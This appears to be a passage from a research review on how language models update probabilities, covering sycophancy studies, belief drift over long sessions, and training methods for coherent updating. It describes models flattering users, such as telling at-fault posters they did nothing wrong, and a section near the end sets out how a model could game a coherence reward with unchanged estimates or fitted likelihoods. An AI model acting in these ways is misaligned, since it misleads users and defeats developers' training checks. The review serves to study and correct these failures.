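Samanta and colleagues compared how models behaved when they took part in a conversation and when they only read the evidence. They used the same seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models as in the coin-flip task, and again read the token probabilities of single-letter answers. One task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In some runs, the model saw each post piece by piece, and its turns contained only neutral acknowledgements. In others, a second language model played the poster and the tested model replied as an adviser.

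Models that took part gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. The bias was largest early, when the evidence was ambiguous, and the larger models reduced it as more facts emerged. By the end, taking part had made the models less accurate about posters who were at fault and more accurate about those who were not. With the two groups weighted equally, the overall error clearly changed only for Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, where it increased.

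So the harm falls mainly on people who need to hear that they were wrong. Even Llama 3 70B, which distinguished the two groups best, ended up giving the at-fault posters an average probability of only 36% to 51% of being at fault, depending on how they told their story. However, this evidence is thin because there were only 14 such posters.

The poster's style affected the models' replies more than their verdicts. When posters blamed themselves, the models told them they had done nothing wrong in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% for other styles. In one case, a poster apologised for texting someone late at night, and Llama 3 3B replied that they had done nothing wrong. Its estimate of the probability that the poster was at fault fell from 46% at the start of the conversation to 25% at the end. Because the reassurance stayed in the conversation, the model may have treated it as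 evidence that the poster was not at fault.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of taking part. The readers' prompt told the model to judge the poster, but the advisers' prompt told it to have a conversation, ask questions and not just agree. The simulated posters also reworded the facts and sometimes revealed them late. Any of these differences could have changed the verdict.

In the medical task, the models sorted patients into four levels of urgency: emergency, urgent, observation or routine. When the simulated patients reported their symptoms accurately, taking part lowered the final probability of the correct level in five of the seven models, by 5.4 to 17.3 percentage points. The changes for Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B were within the margin of error. These patients described their symptoms neutrally and did not push for a diagnosis, so the drop is unlikely to have come from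 models agreeing with a user's opinion.

The models also pushed intermediate cases towards the extremes. Depending on the model, they classified 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. Smaller models tended to rate observation cases as urgent, while larger ones tended to rate them as routine, so a patient who needed observation could be sent home.

Other simulated patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style. Several models rated urgency more accurately when the question included the inferred style, so they had not made full use of that inference.

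### After a debate or a long book

Many people now use a model in long sessions, where it accumulates arguments and documents. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task and then repeated the question. In some tasks, another model argued the opposite side of a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In others, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, before answering survey questions on politics. The table shows the share of stated answers that changed.

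| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

After a debate, the models' choice of action also changed in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude changed its actions more often than its stated opinions. Geng and colleagues conclude that long use makes models' opinions and actions unreliable.

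A model can coherently change its answer after a good argument, though, and many of these questions concern values for which there is no correct probability. The direction of the change is better evidence of incoherence. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, GPT-5's answers after a debate moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original position. The martingale property implies that a listener who knows the other side will argue its case whatever the facts should not expect to move towards that side on average. Some of the movement could be noise, because a random change in an extreme answer is more likely to bring it towards the middle.

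To test whether specific arguments caused the change, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most related to each question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers whether it read the original or a version without the 200 most relevant sentences. They attribute the shift to the overall framing of the text. But Grok 4 also changed 90.0% of its answers when it read only those 200 sentences. A long political book makes related points throughout, so many relevant arguments may remain after 200 sentences are removed.

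### How fast users learn about their adviser

A user could limit the harm by learning how reliable the model is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the ten questions in a task and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

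The researchers also asked participants in advance what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer. From this they inferred how many observations each person's prior was worth, n₀. After the tth answer, Bayes' rule requires a change of

(result − previous Bayesian estimate) / (n₀ + t)

where the result is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Participants' changes were only 0.52 times as large. Four other ways of handling unusable answers to the questions about n₀ gave figures of 0.47 to 0.49. Errors in n₀ could make people look somewhat more conservative than they were.

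Suppose a user expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time, gives that expectation the weight of ten observations, and then sees the adviser get three out of ten answers right. Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 55%. A user who adjusts by only 0.52 times that much still expects 67%. This matters because, by the study's estimates, raising a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90% roughly doubled the odds that the participant would let it answer.

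Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If someone's estimate at the end of one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next task was about three points higher. The study counts this as irrational, but it can be reasonable to expect a system that is bad at one task to be worse at another. Participants could not have known that the designers had fixed each accuracy level separately.

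Real users usually have a harder time learning, because few of them see the right answer straight away. Also, when an adviser gives probabilities, one outcome is weak evidence of whether its estimate was good.

### Counting one's own opinion twice

Suppose a user starts at 25%, reads one report from a source that is right 65% of the time, and correctly moves to 38.2%. The user mentions this view to a chatbot, which has no other information about the subject and agrees. If the user treats the agreement as an independent report of the same quality, the estimate rises to 53.5%. If the user asks again in another conversation and treats the same response as further evidence, it rises to 68.1%, because the user has counted one report three times.

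How much weight the user should give the chatbot's agreement depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong. If a sycophantic chatbot agrees with 95% of correct opinions and 90% of incorrect ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and should raise the user's estimate only from 38.2% to 39.5%. Its disagreement is much stronger evidence: the likelihood ratio is 0.5, which should lower the estimate to 23.6%.

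A chatbot can produce the same effect without stating an opinion, by choosing which facts to mention. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who suspects a pattern and asks for more evidence. The chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the user were right, and the user treats these as a fair sample of the world and updates by Bayes' rule. The user becomes more confident with every example, although the examples provide no information about whether the pattern is real. This happens even if the user doesn't favour confirming evidence, because the chatbot selects the examples.

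*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of a whole conversation. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and telling the user about its sycophancy both made false beliefs less likely, but neither eliminated the problem. These are mathematical models, so they show that a rational user can be vulnerable but don't measure how often real users are misled.

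### Coherent advice that is steadily wrong

Making an adviser coherent doesn't always help its user. Suppose an adviser assumes that a home test is positive on 60% of days in people with a disease and 30% of days in healthy people. The test is actually positive on 60% of days in both groups, so it is useless. A healthy person whose prior probability of disease is 30% takes the test for 20 days and gets 12 positives and 8 negatives. The adviser updates coherently, doubling the odds of disease for each positive and multiplying them by 4/7 for each negative, and reaches a probability of 95.2% that the person is ill.

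This adviser gives the same answer in every conversation and for every ordering of the results, and more testing will usually make it more certain. An adviser with the same wrong likelihoods that kept only 80% of its previous log-odds at each step would hover around 72% and fall to about 29% after three negative results in a row. It would still be wrong, but less so on average, so this is one way that heuristic updates can be more accurate than exact Bayesian ones. The swings in its estimate might also lead the user to seek a second opinion.

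The healthy person's results would not reveal the coherent adviser's mistake, because 12 positives in 20 days is exactly what the adviser would predict for someone who is ill. Someone could detect the mistake only by following many such patients and finding that about 30% of them had the disease, not 95%.

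## Training and tools that make updating more coherent

A developer can use outcomes from many patients to train an adviser as well as to check one. With enough data and the right scoring rule, the adviser should learn to update its estimates coherently without being taught Bayes' rule.

### Why outcomes could be enough

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability q and then learns whether it is true. Her log loss is −log(q) if the claim is true and −log(1 − q) if it is false, so a confident mistake is expensive. If the true posterior given the evidence so far is p, her expected loss is

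L(q) = −p × log(q) − (1 − p) × log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. For the 25% claim with one supporting report, the true posterior is 38.2%, and answering 38.2% gives an expected loss of 0.665. The expected loss is 0.681 for a conservative answer of 30%, 0.693 for an over-updated answer of 50%, and 0.813 for an answer of 65%, which ignores the prior.

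If someone scores the forecaster after every piece of evidence, her total loss is the sum of these terms. She can give a different answer to every sequence of evidence, so she can minimise each term separately, and she gets the lowest total by giving the true posterior every time. Those posteriors don't depend on the order of independent reports, don't change when a copy of an earlier report arrives, and don't drift on average.

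She never has to see p, because among many claims with the same evidence, a fraction p turn out to be true, and those outcomes alone push her answer towards p. The Brier score has the same property, because its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A language model's basic training is similar, because the log loss scores the model's token probabilities against the token that follows. *Everything Is Prediction* describes this as learning a chain of predictions under a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that rewards honest probabilities. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a Bayesian predictor also adapts fastest, on average, to tasks drawn from the mixture it trained on.

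### What gets in the way

Limited data is one obstacle. With 100 cases of the 25% claim and one supporting report, the observed share of true claims has a standard error of about five percentage points. Six reports can form 64 different sequences, so each sequence has far fewer cases. A learner must therefore generalise from some sequences to others, and log loss does not compare its answers to two orderings of the same reports. Small errors also have little effect on the loss. Answering 43% instead of 38.2% raises the average log loss by only 0.005.

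Scoring only the final answer removes the incentive to give good intermediate ones. For example, the over-updating medical adviser would receive no penalty for recommending treatment too early if the second test then came back negative.

Unfamiliar evidence is also a problem, because the loss covers only what occurred in training. A model trained only on original reports could handle all of them correctly and still count the same evidence twice when given a copy.

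Training on ordinary text scores a model on how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not what they wrote turned out to be true. If the writers overreacted to evidence, a model that predicts their words perfectly will reproduce the overreaction.

### Learning from a Bayesian assistant's guesses

A developer can train a model on the answers of a program that applies Bayes' rule, rather than on outcomes. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this with a flight recommendation task in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

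In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, each with fixed preferences that the model has to infer. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it feedback.

The Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it raises the probability of the users who would have made that choice and lowers the rest. It chose the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved only from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning did not help the models much, and neither did increasing the number of rounds from five to 30. According to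 Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on ten conversations per user. In one version of the training data, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it gave the same guesses as the Bayesian assistant, which were often wrong in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five. Random guessing would give 33%.

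| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% → 37% | 36% → 38% | 37% → 37% |
| Correct answers | 50% → 61% | 48% → 62% | 43% → 53% |
| Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% → 76% | 57% → 75% | 55% → 68% |

Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on correct answers because the guesses are less noisy and there were only 6,240 conversations to learn from. Suppose the evidence after two rounds leaves a 60% chance that the user wants flight A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The correct answer is A in only 60% of such cases, but the Bayesian assistant recommends A every time, so the model can learn the pattern from fewer examples. With unlimited data, training on the correct answer after every round, as the log-loss argument recommends, should produce a model at least as accurate as the Bayesian assistant.

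The method teaches a model to choose well, but not necessarily to state good probabilities. A model that imitates the guesses perfectly will put nearly 100% of its token probability on A, which no longer reflects the 60% chance.

The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a web-shopping task with real products, for which an exact Bayesian model would be hard to write. Both tasks still involve inferring someone's tastes from their choices, so the improvement does not show that the models would weigh a laboratory result or a news item any better.

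### What the training changes inside the model

A model could imitate the assistant's choices without estimating the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates inside the three Gemma models from the flight task. They call these estimates beliefs, although the models never state them.

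The version trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When it was wrong, it also favoured the assistant's second choice over its last more strongly, giving them average probabilities of 52% and 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either version's accuracy, but individual recommendations could still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

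Tsvilodub and colleagues read the internal estimates with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Probes could recover the user's likely preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the version trained on guesses. They recovered almost nothing from the untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the estimate, the researchers averaged the activations for users with a strong preference, such as for cheap flights, and blended this average into the model's activations during other conversations. If it does, its recommendation should change whenever the assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. The version trained on guesses did this 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the version trained on correct answers.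 Both kinds of case were weighted equally, so chance is 50%.

Next, they swapped the two versions' average estimates. The version trained on correct answers rose from 52% to 61% when it used the other version's estimates, while the version trained on guesses fell from 77% to 61%. Better estimates therefore explain part of the advantage of training on guesses, but the version trained on correct answers still made poorer use of them.

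A separate test used a formula to pick the best recommendation from each version's decoded estimates. The formula's picks matched the Bayesian assistant's 86% of the time for the version trained on guesses and 78% for the other. This suggests that about 8 points of the original 15-point gap come from the estimates and about 7 from how the model uses them.

The experiments also give some evidence on whether models keep a running estimate. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the paths a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. When information could only pass from one round to the next, agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. The model seems to work more like the people in Sarnoff's card experiment, who looked at all the cards together, than like someone revising a previous number.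 This is tentative, because both restrictions reduced agreement considerably.

### Training on a model's own most coherent answers

Bayesian teaching requires a task simple enough for a program to solve exactly. Atwell and colleagues avoided this requirement by using a model's own probability estimates as the standard. They applied their coherence check to Llama 3.2 1B's answers to their three kinds of question.

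Their first method, BayesSFT, selects the 200 most coherent posteriors for each kind of question and fine-tunes the model to give them. The second, BayesDPO, shows the model two candidate posteriors and trains it to prefer the more coherent one. In both cases, the right answer is the same whether or not the prompt includes someone's opinion.

When Atwell and colleagues sampled several answers each time, both methods significantly reduced the gap between stated and implied posteriors on the same kinds of question. The effects on sycophancy were less consistent. The table shows the average shift in log-odds when the model stated a percentage directly.

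| Llama 3.2 1B | User's opinion compared with none | Named person's opinion compared with none | User's opinion compared with a named person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| BayesSFT | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.120 |
| BayesDPO | 0.696 | 0.294 | 0.408 |

BayesSFT almost eliminated the user's extra influence, but largely by making the model defer to other people as well. With several samples per question, it increased the total shift caused by a user's opinion from 0.505 to 0.774, while BayesDPO reduced it to 0.344. The training target is also questionable, because a model that fully met it would ignore every opinion, including those of informed users.

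Atwell and colleagues also tried correcting the model's probabilities after it gave them. They adjusted the priors to match observed frequencies, then multiplied the posterior odds by the same factor that the prior odds had changed by. In the diabetes example, the model's prior was 30%, its stated posterior was 80%, and its likelihoods implied a posterior of 63.2%. If only 20% of such patients have diabetes, the correction lowers the stated posterior to 70% and the implied one to 50%.

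This correction can improve accuracy, but it cannot make an update more coherent on the log-odds scale. Both posteriors move by the same amount on that scale, so the gap between them stays at 0.85 in this example, even though it grows from 16.8 to 20 percentage points. The average squared gap fell in the experiment, but this must reflect where the corrected numbers lay on the probability scale rather than better use of the evidence.

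### Rewarding probabilities or decisions

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a developer rewards a model for good decisions instead of good probabilities. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various answers and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The three tasks had known posteriors: estimating an outcome from a table of 300 past cases, forecasting hail, and judging from a clinical note whether a patient had a respiratory infection.

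The reward for a probability was 1 minus its squared distance from the true posterior. The reward for a decision depended on how much worse it was than the best choice, given the stated costs of a false alarm and a missed case. Some models received only one kind of reward, and others received both on separate questions. The remaining models stated a probability, then earned a reward for choosing the action that best fitted it.

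Each cell gives the change in the squared error of the probability, then the change in decision loss. Both are from tests in which the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. Decision loss is a share of the worst possible loss, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Reward | Table of cases | Hail | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | −0.072 / −0.031 | −0.130 / −0.024 | −0.089 / −0.025 |
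| Decision only | −0.015 / −0.015 | −0.024 / −0.184 | −0.040 / −0.180 |
| Both, on separate questions | −0.071 / −0.042 | −0.137 / −0.159 | −0.079 / −0.153 |
| Probability, then matching decision | −0.071 / −0.041 | −0.137 / −0.008 | −0.086 / −0.042 |

On the hail task, rewarding decisions greatly improved the model's decisions but hardly changed its stated probabilities. The training used nine cost levels, so always deciding correctly would in effect require estimating the posterior to within about ten points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model instead learned a shortcut to the decision. When it had to state a probability before deciding, its improvement in decision loss shrank from 0.184 to 0.032.

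Better probabilities did not automatically lead to better decisions either. After the model was trained on hail probabilities alone, its decision loss fell by 0.024 in separate conversations but by 0.111 when it could see the probability it had just given. A user can get some of this benefit without training by asking for a probability before a decision, because the original model also made better decisions after stating one.

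The gains extended to cost levels that the models had not seen in training. Models rewarded for decisions alone, or for both decisions and probabilities, also did better when Sun and colleagues added the option to defer a decision. Training Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results. But the researchers trained a separate version for each task, so the results do not show whether training on the hail task would help with the task about patients. The models also received all the evidence at once, so they learned to estimate a posterior but not to revise it as new evidence arrived.

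Their reward for probabilities requires the true posterior, which is rarely available outside a simulation. Real outcomes can be used instead, because reporting the true posterior also gives the lowest expected Brier score against outcomes, but they are noisier, so more cases are needed.

### Training with source history

Training a model not to count the same evidence twice requires data in which some reports are copies. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, wrote problems that label each report as a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one. The problems also give the model each source's record of correct and incorrect measurements.

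Suppose a source has been right eight times and wrong twice, and every level of reliability was equally likely beforehand. Its next measurement has a 9/12 probability of being right, so it multiplies the odds by 3 and moves an estimate from 50% to 75%. A second measurement that agrees raises the estimate to 88.2%. It multiplies the odds by only 2.5 because both measurements depend on the same uncertain reliability. Reporting the first measurement again, instead of taking a second, leaves the estimate at 75%. A model instructed to count each source once would discard the second measurement as well as the repeated report.

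Huang and colleagues' method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, presents each problem in several matched versions. One penalty is the log loss against the exact posterior. The others compare answers across versions, which log loss does not do. They penalize the model if repeating a report changes its estimate, if new evidence after a series of repeats moves the estimate by the wrong amount, or if the order of the reports affects it.

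The table compares this method with training on the log loss alone. Both columns for each model are in log-odds.

| | Qwen3-4B, log loss only | Qwen3-4B, full method | Phi-4-mini, log loss only | Phi-4-mini, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Shift after eight repeats | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

A shift of 1.01 would move an estimate of 50% to 73%, and a shift of 0.09 would move it to 52%.

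A model that ignored every report would also ignore repeats, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same result, where one was a repeat and the other a new measurement. They measured how well the difference between the model's two answers matched the correct difference, with 1 as the ideal. Log-loss training scored 0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for Phi. The full method scored 0.78 and 0.77, which shows that the models trained with it had learned to distinguish new evidence from old.

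The comparison somewhat favors the full method, because log-loss training used seven versions of each problem with no pure repeats, while the full method used 13 versions that included them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing repeats rather than from comparing answers. Training the log-loss models on the exact posterior for repeats as well would settle this.

When the test used priors and source records that had not appeared in training, the full method still responded better to new evidence than log-loss training did, but its estimates were further from the exact posterior. The results are also limited to prompts that stated every report's origin correctly. Larger models may not need this training, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved similar problems from Shao and colleagues almost perfectly at low reasoning effort.

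Huang and colleagues simulated people who repeated a model's conclusions back to it more often when it was more confident. The full method reduced the resulting drift and the model's later errors by 65% to 91%. Because the simulated people followed a fixed rule, the experiment shows that the method can interrupt this feedback loop, but not how often such loops form in practice.

### How a model could game a coherence reward

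Coherence is attractive as a reward because a developer can calculate it for any question, even one without a known answer. But a model can earn a perfect score without using evidence well.

A model rewarded for following Bayes' rule can earn the reward without changing its estimate. In the diabetes example, it could give a prior of 30%, rate a high glucose reading as equally common in people with and without diabetes, and give a posterior of 30%. These numbers follow Bayes' rule exactly. A reward for having no predictable drift has the same weakness.

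A model can also choose likelihoods to fit its posterior. For example, to reach 80% after the high reading, it can put the probability of such a reading at 60% for people with diabetes and 6.4% for people without it. This is easiest when the model gives the likelihoods last in the same conversation. Likelihoods of zero also work, as in the experiment with the doctor and the nurse.

These arguments concern what the reward permits, and none of the studies above reports a model learning to do either. BayesSFT and BayesDPO make the second trick harder because they calculate their targets from the numbers the model gave before training. Selecting the most coherent answers could still favour cases where the model rated the evidence as weak and barely changed its estimate. A system that collected new likelihoods throughout training and rewarded agreement with them would be more vulnerable to the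 second trick.

Adding a score on outcomes penalizes both tricks. If the model's original likelihoods of 60% and 15% are right, a coherent forecaster has an average log loss of 0.511 after seeing the glucose reading, compared with 0.611 for a model that stays at 30%. After a high reading, the correct answer of 63.2% has an expected loss of 0.658, compared with 0.734 for an answer of 80%. Likelihoods are also forecasts, so a developer with medical records can score them directly by checking how often people with and without diabetes have high readings.

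An outcome score already has its minimum at the true posterior, but training for coherence also gives the model feedback when outcomes are few or years away. A model trained on both might learn to update properly on the kinds of question that have outcomes and leave its estimates unchanged on the rest. Scoring outcomes for a random sample of questions from every subject would make that strategy harder to learn. Outcome scores also matter for methods that train a model to agree with itself, like the fine-tuning in *From Drift to Coherence*, since stable answers are not necessarily accurate.

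### Keeping the arithmetic outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let a program combine the evidence. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the program is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Suppose the question is whether to build a charging station at a certain place. The language model first lists factors that could matter, such as traffic and access to the power grid, and the possible values of each. It then rates 128 random combinations of values on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

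The program searches for a probability for each value, pⱼ, that best reproduces those ratings under the formula

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)]

This is the same as starting from even odds and adding the log-odds of each factor. For a particular place, the model only has to decide which values fit the description. Two descriptions with the same values therefore get the same probability, even if they are worded differently. Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's estimates agreed with human judgements in 30% more cases than the model's direct estimates.

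The formula sets the prior at 50%, so it neglects the base rate unless the model's ratings already account for it. It also treats the factors as independent. Suppose heavy traffic and a busy junction are the same fact, and the model rates a place with both at 80%. The program divides the evidence equally between them, giving each a probability of 67%. If a description mentions only the junction and the program treats heavy and light traffic as equally likely, the estimate is 65%, although the right answer is 80%.

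*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) proposes a stricter division between reading evidence and combining it. The model reads each source separately and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and a record of where the information came from. The category depends on observable features, such as the source's length and whether the model gave a grounded reason, rather than on the model's stated confidence, which is often poorly calibrated. Past outcomes then show how often the conclusions in each category are right.

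Many systems of this kind only count how many sources support a conclusion. Wu shows that this ignores silent sources. Suppose the prior is 20%, and a source supports the conclusion 90% of the time if the conclusion is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each supporting source adds 1.50 to the log-odds, and each silent one subtracts 2.08. Counting gives a score of two whether two of three sources support the conclusion or two of six do, but the probability is 39% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

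A source's silence counts against a conclusion only if the source would probably have mentioned it. If four newspapers reprint one story and leave out a detail, the four omissions are not independent evidence. Wu's method discounts sources with a common origin, using the record of where each item came from. The formula is still a proposal, as the working system Wu measured adds up hand-set weights instead. When there are only a few sources of similar quality, Wu recommends giving the model all of them in one prompt, because a model that reads them separately can't interpret one in the light of another.

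Such tools made the most sense when models were bad at arithmetic. BED-LLM, a system for choosing informative questions, assumes that models judge probabilities poorly and handles much of the calculation outside the model. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models performed about as well when they did the full updates themselves, and concluded that this outside calculation may no longer be necessary. The researchers would still keep an explicit record of the current probabilities, so that different conversations start from the same numbers and people can inspect them.

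An external formula can still be useful when a small model must answer quickly or when someone has to audit every step, but it cannot correct errors in the likelihoods it receives. In Murphy's forecasting tests, a formula that combined a model's ratings of the evidence did worse than the model's own estimate.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies suit different failures, and each needs something that may not be available.

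| Failure | Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic when the likelihoods are known | Reasoning mode, code or an external formula | All the relevant numbers |
| Little learning after the first piece of evidence | Bayesian teaching | A similar task that a program can solve exactly |
| Double counting | Training with source history, or a discount for common origins | A reliable record of where reports came from |
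| Posteriors that contradict the model's own likelihoods | BayesSFT or BayesDPO | Sensible likelihoods |
| Good decisions but poor stated probabilities | A separate reward for probabilities | Posteriors or many outcomes |
| Different probabilities for equivalent descriptions | BIRD | Factors that don't overlap |
| Unsteady estimates during a long search | A written summary such as Murphy's | A model that benefits from one, which GPT-5.4 did not |
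| Wrong likelihoods | Scores on outcomes | Enough resolved cases of the same kind |

A developer who applies only one of these fixes can make the model's advice worse. If a model's conservatism, its tendency to update too little, offsets an error in its likelihoods, correcting only its arithmetic would remove the offset and make its estimates less accurate. Comparing the model's log loss on resolved cases before and after the change would show whether this had happened.
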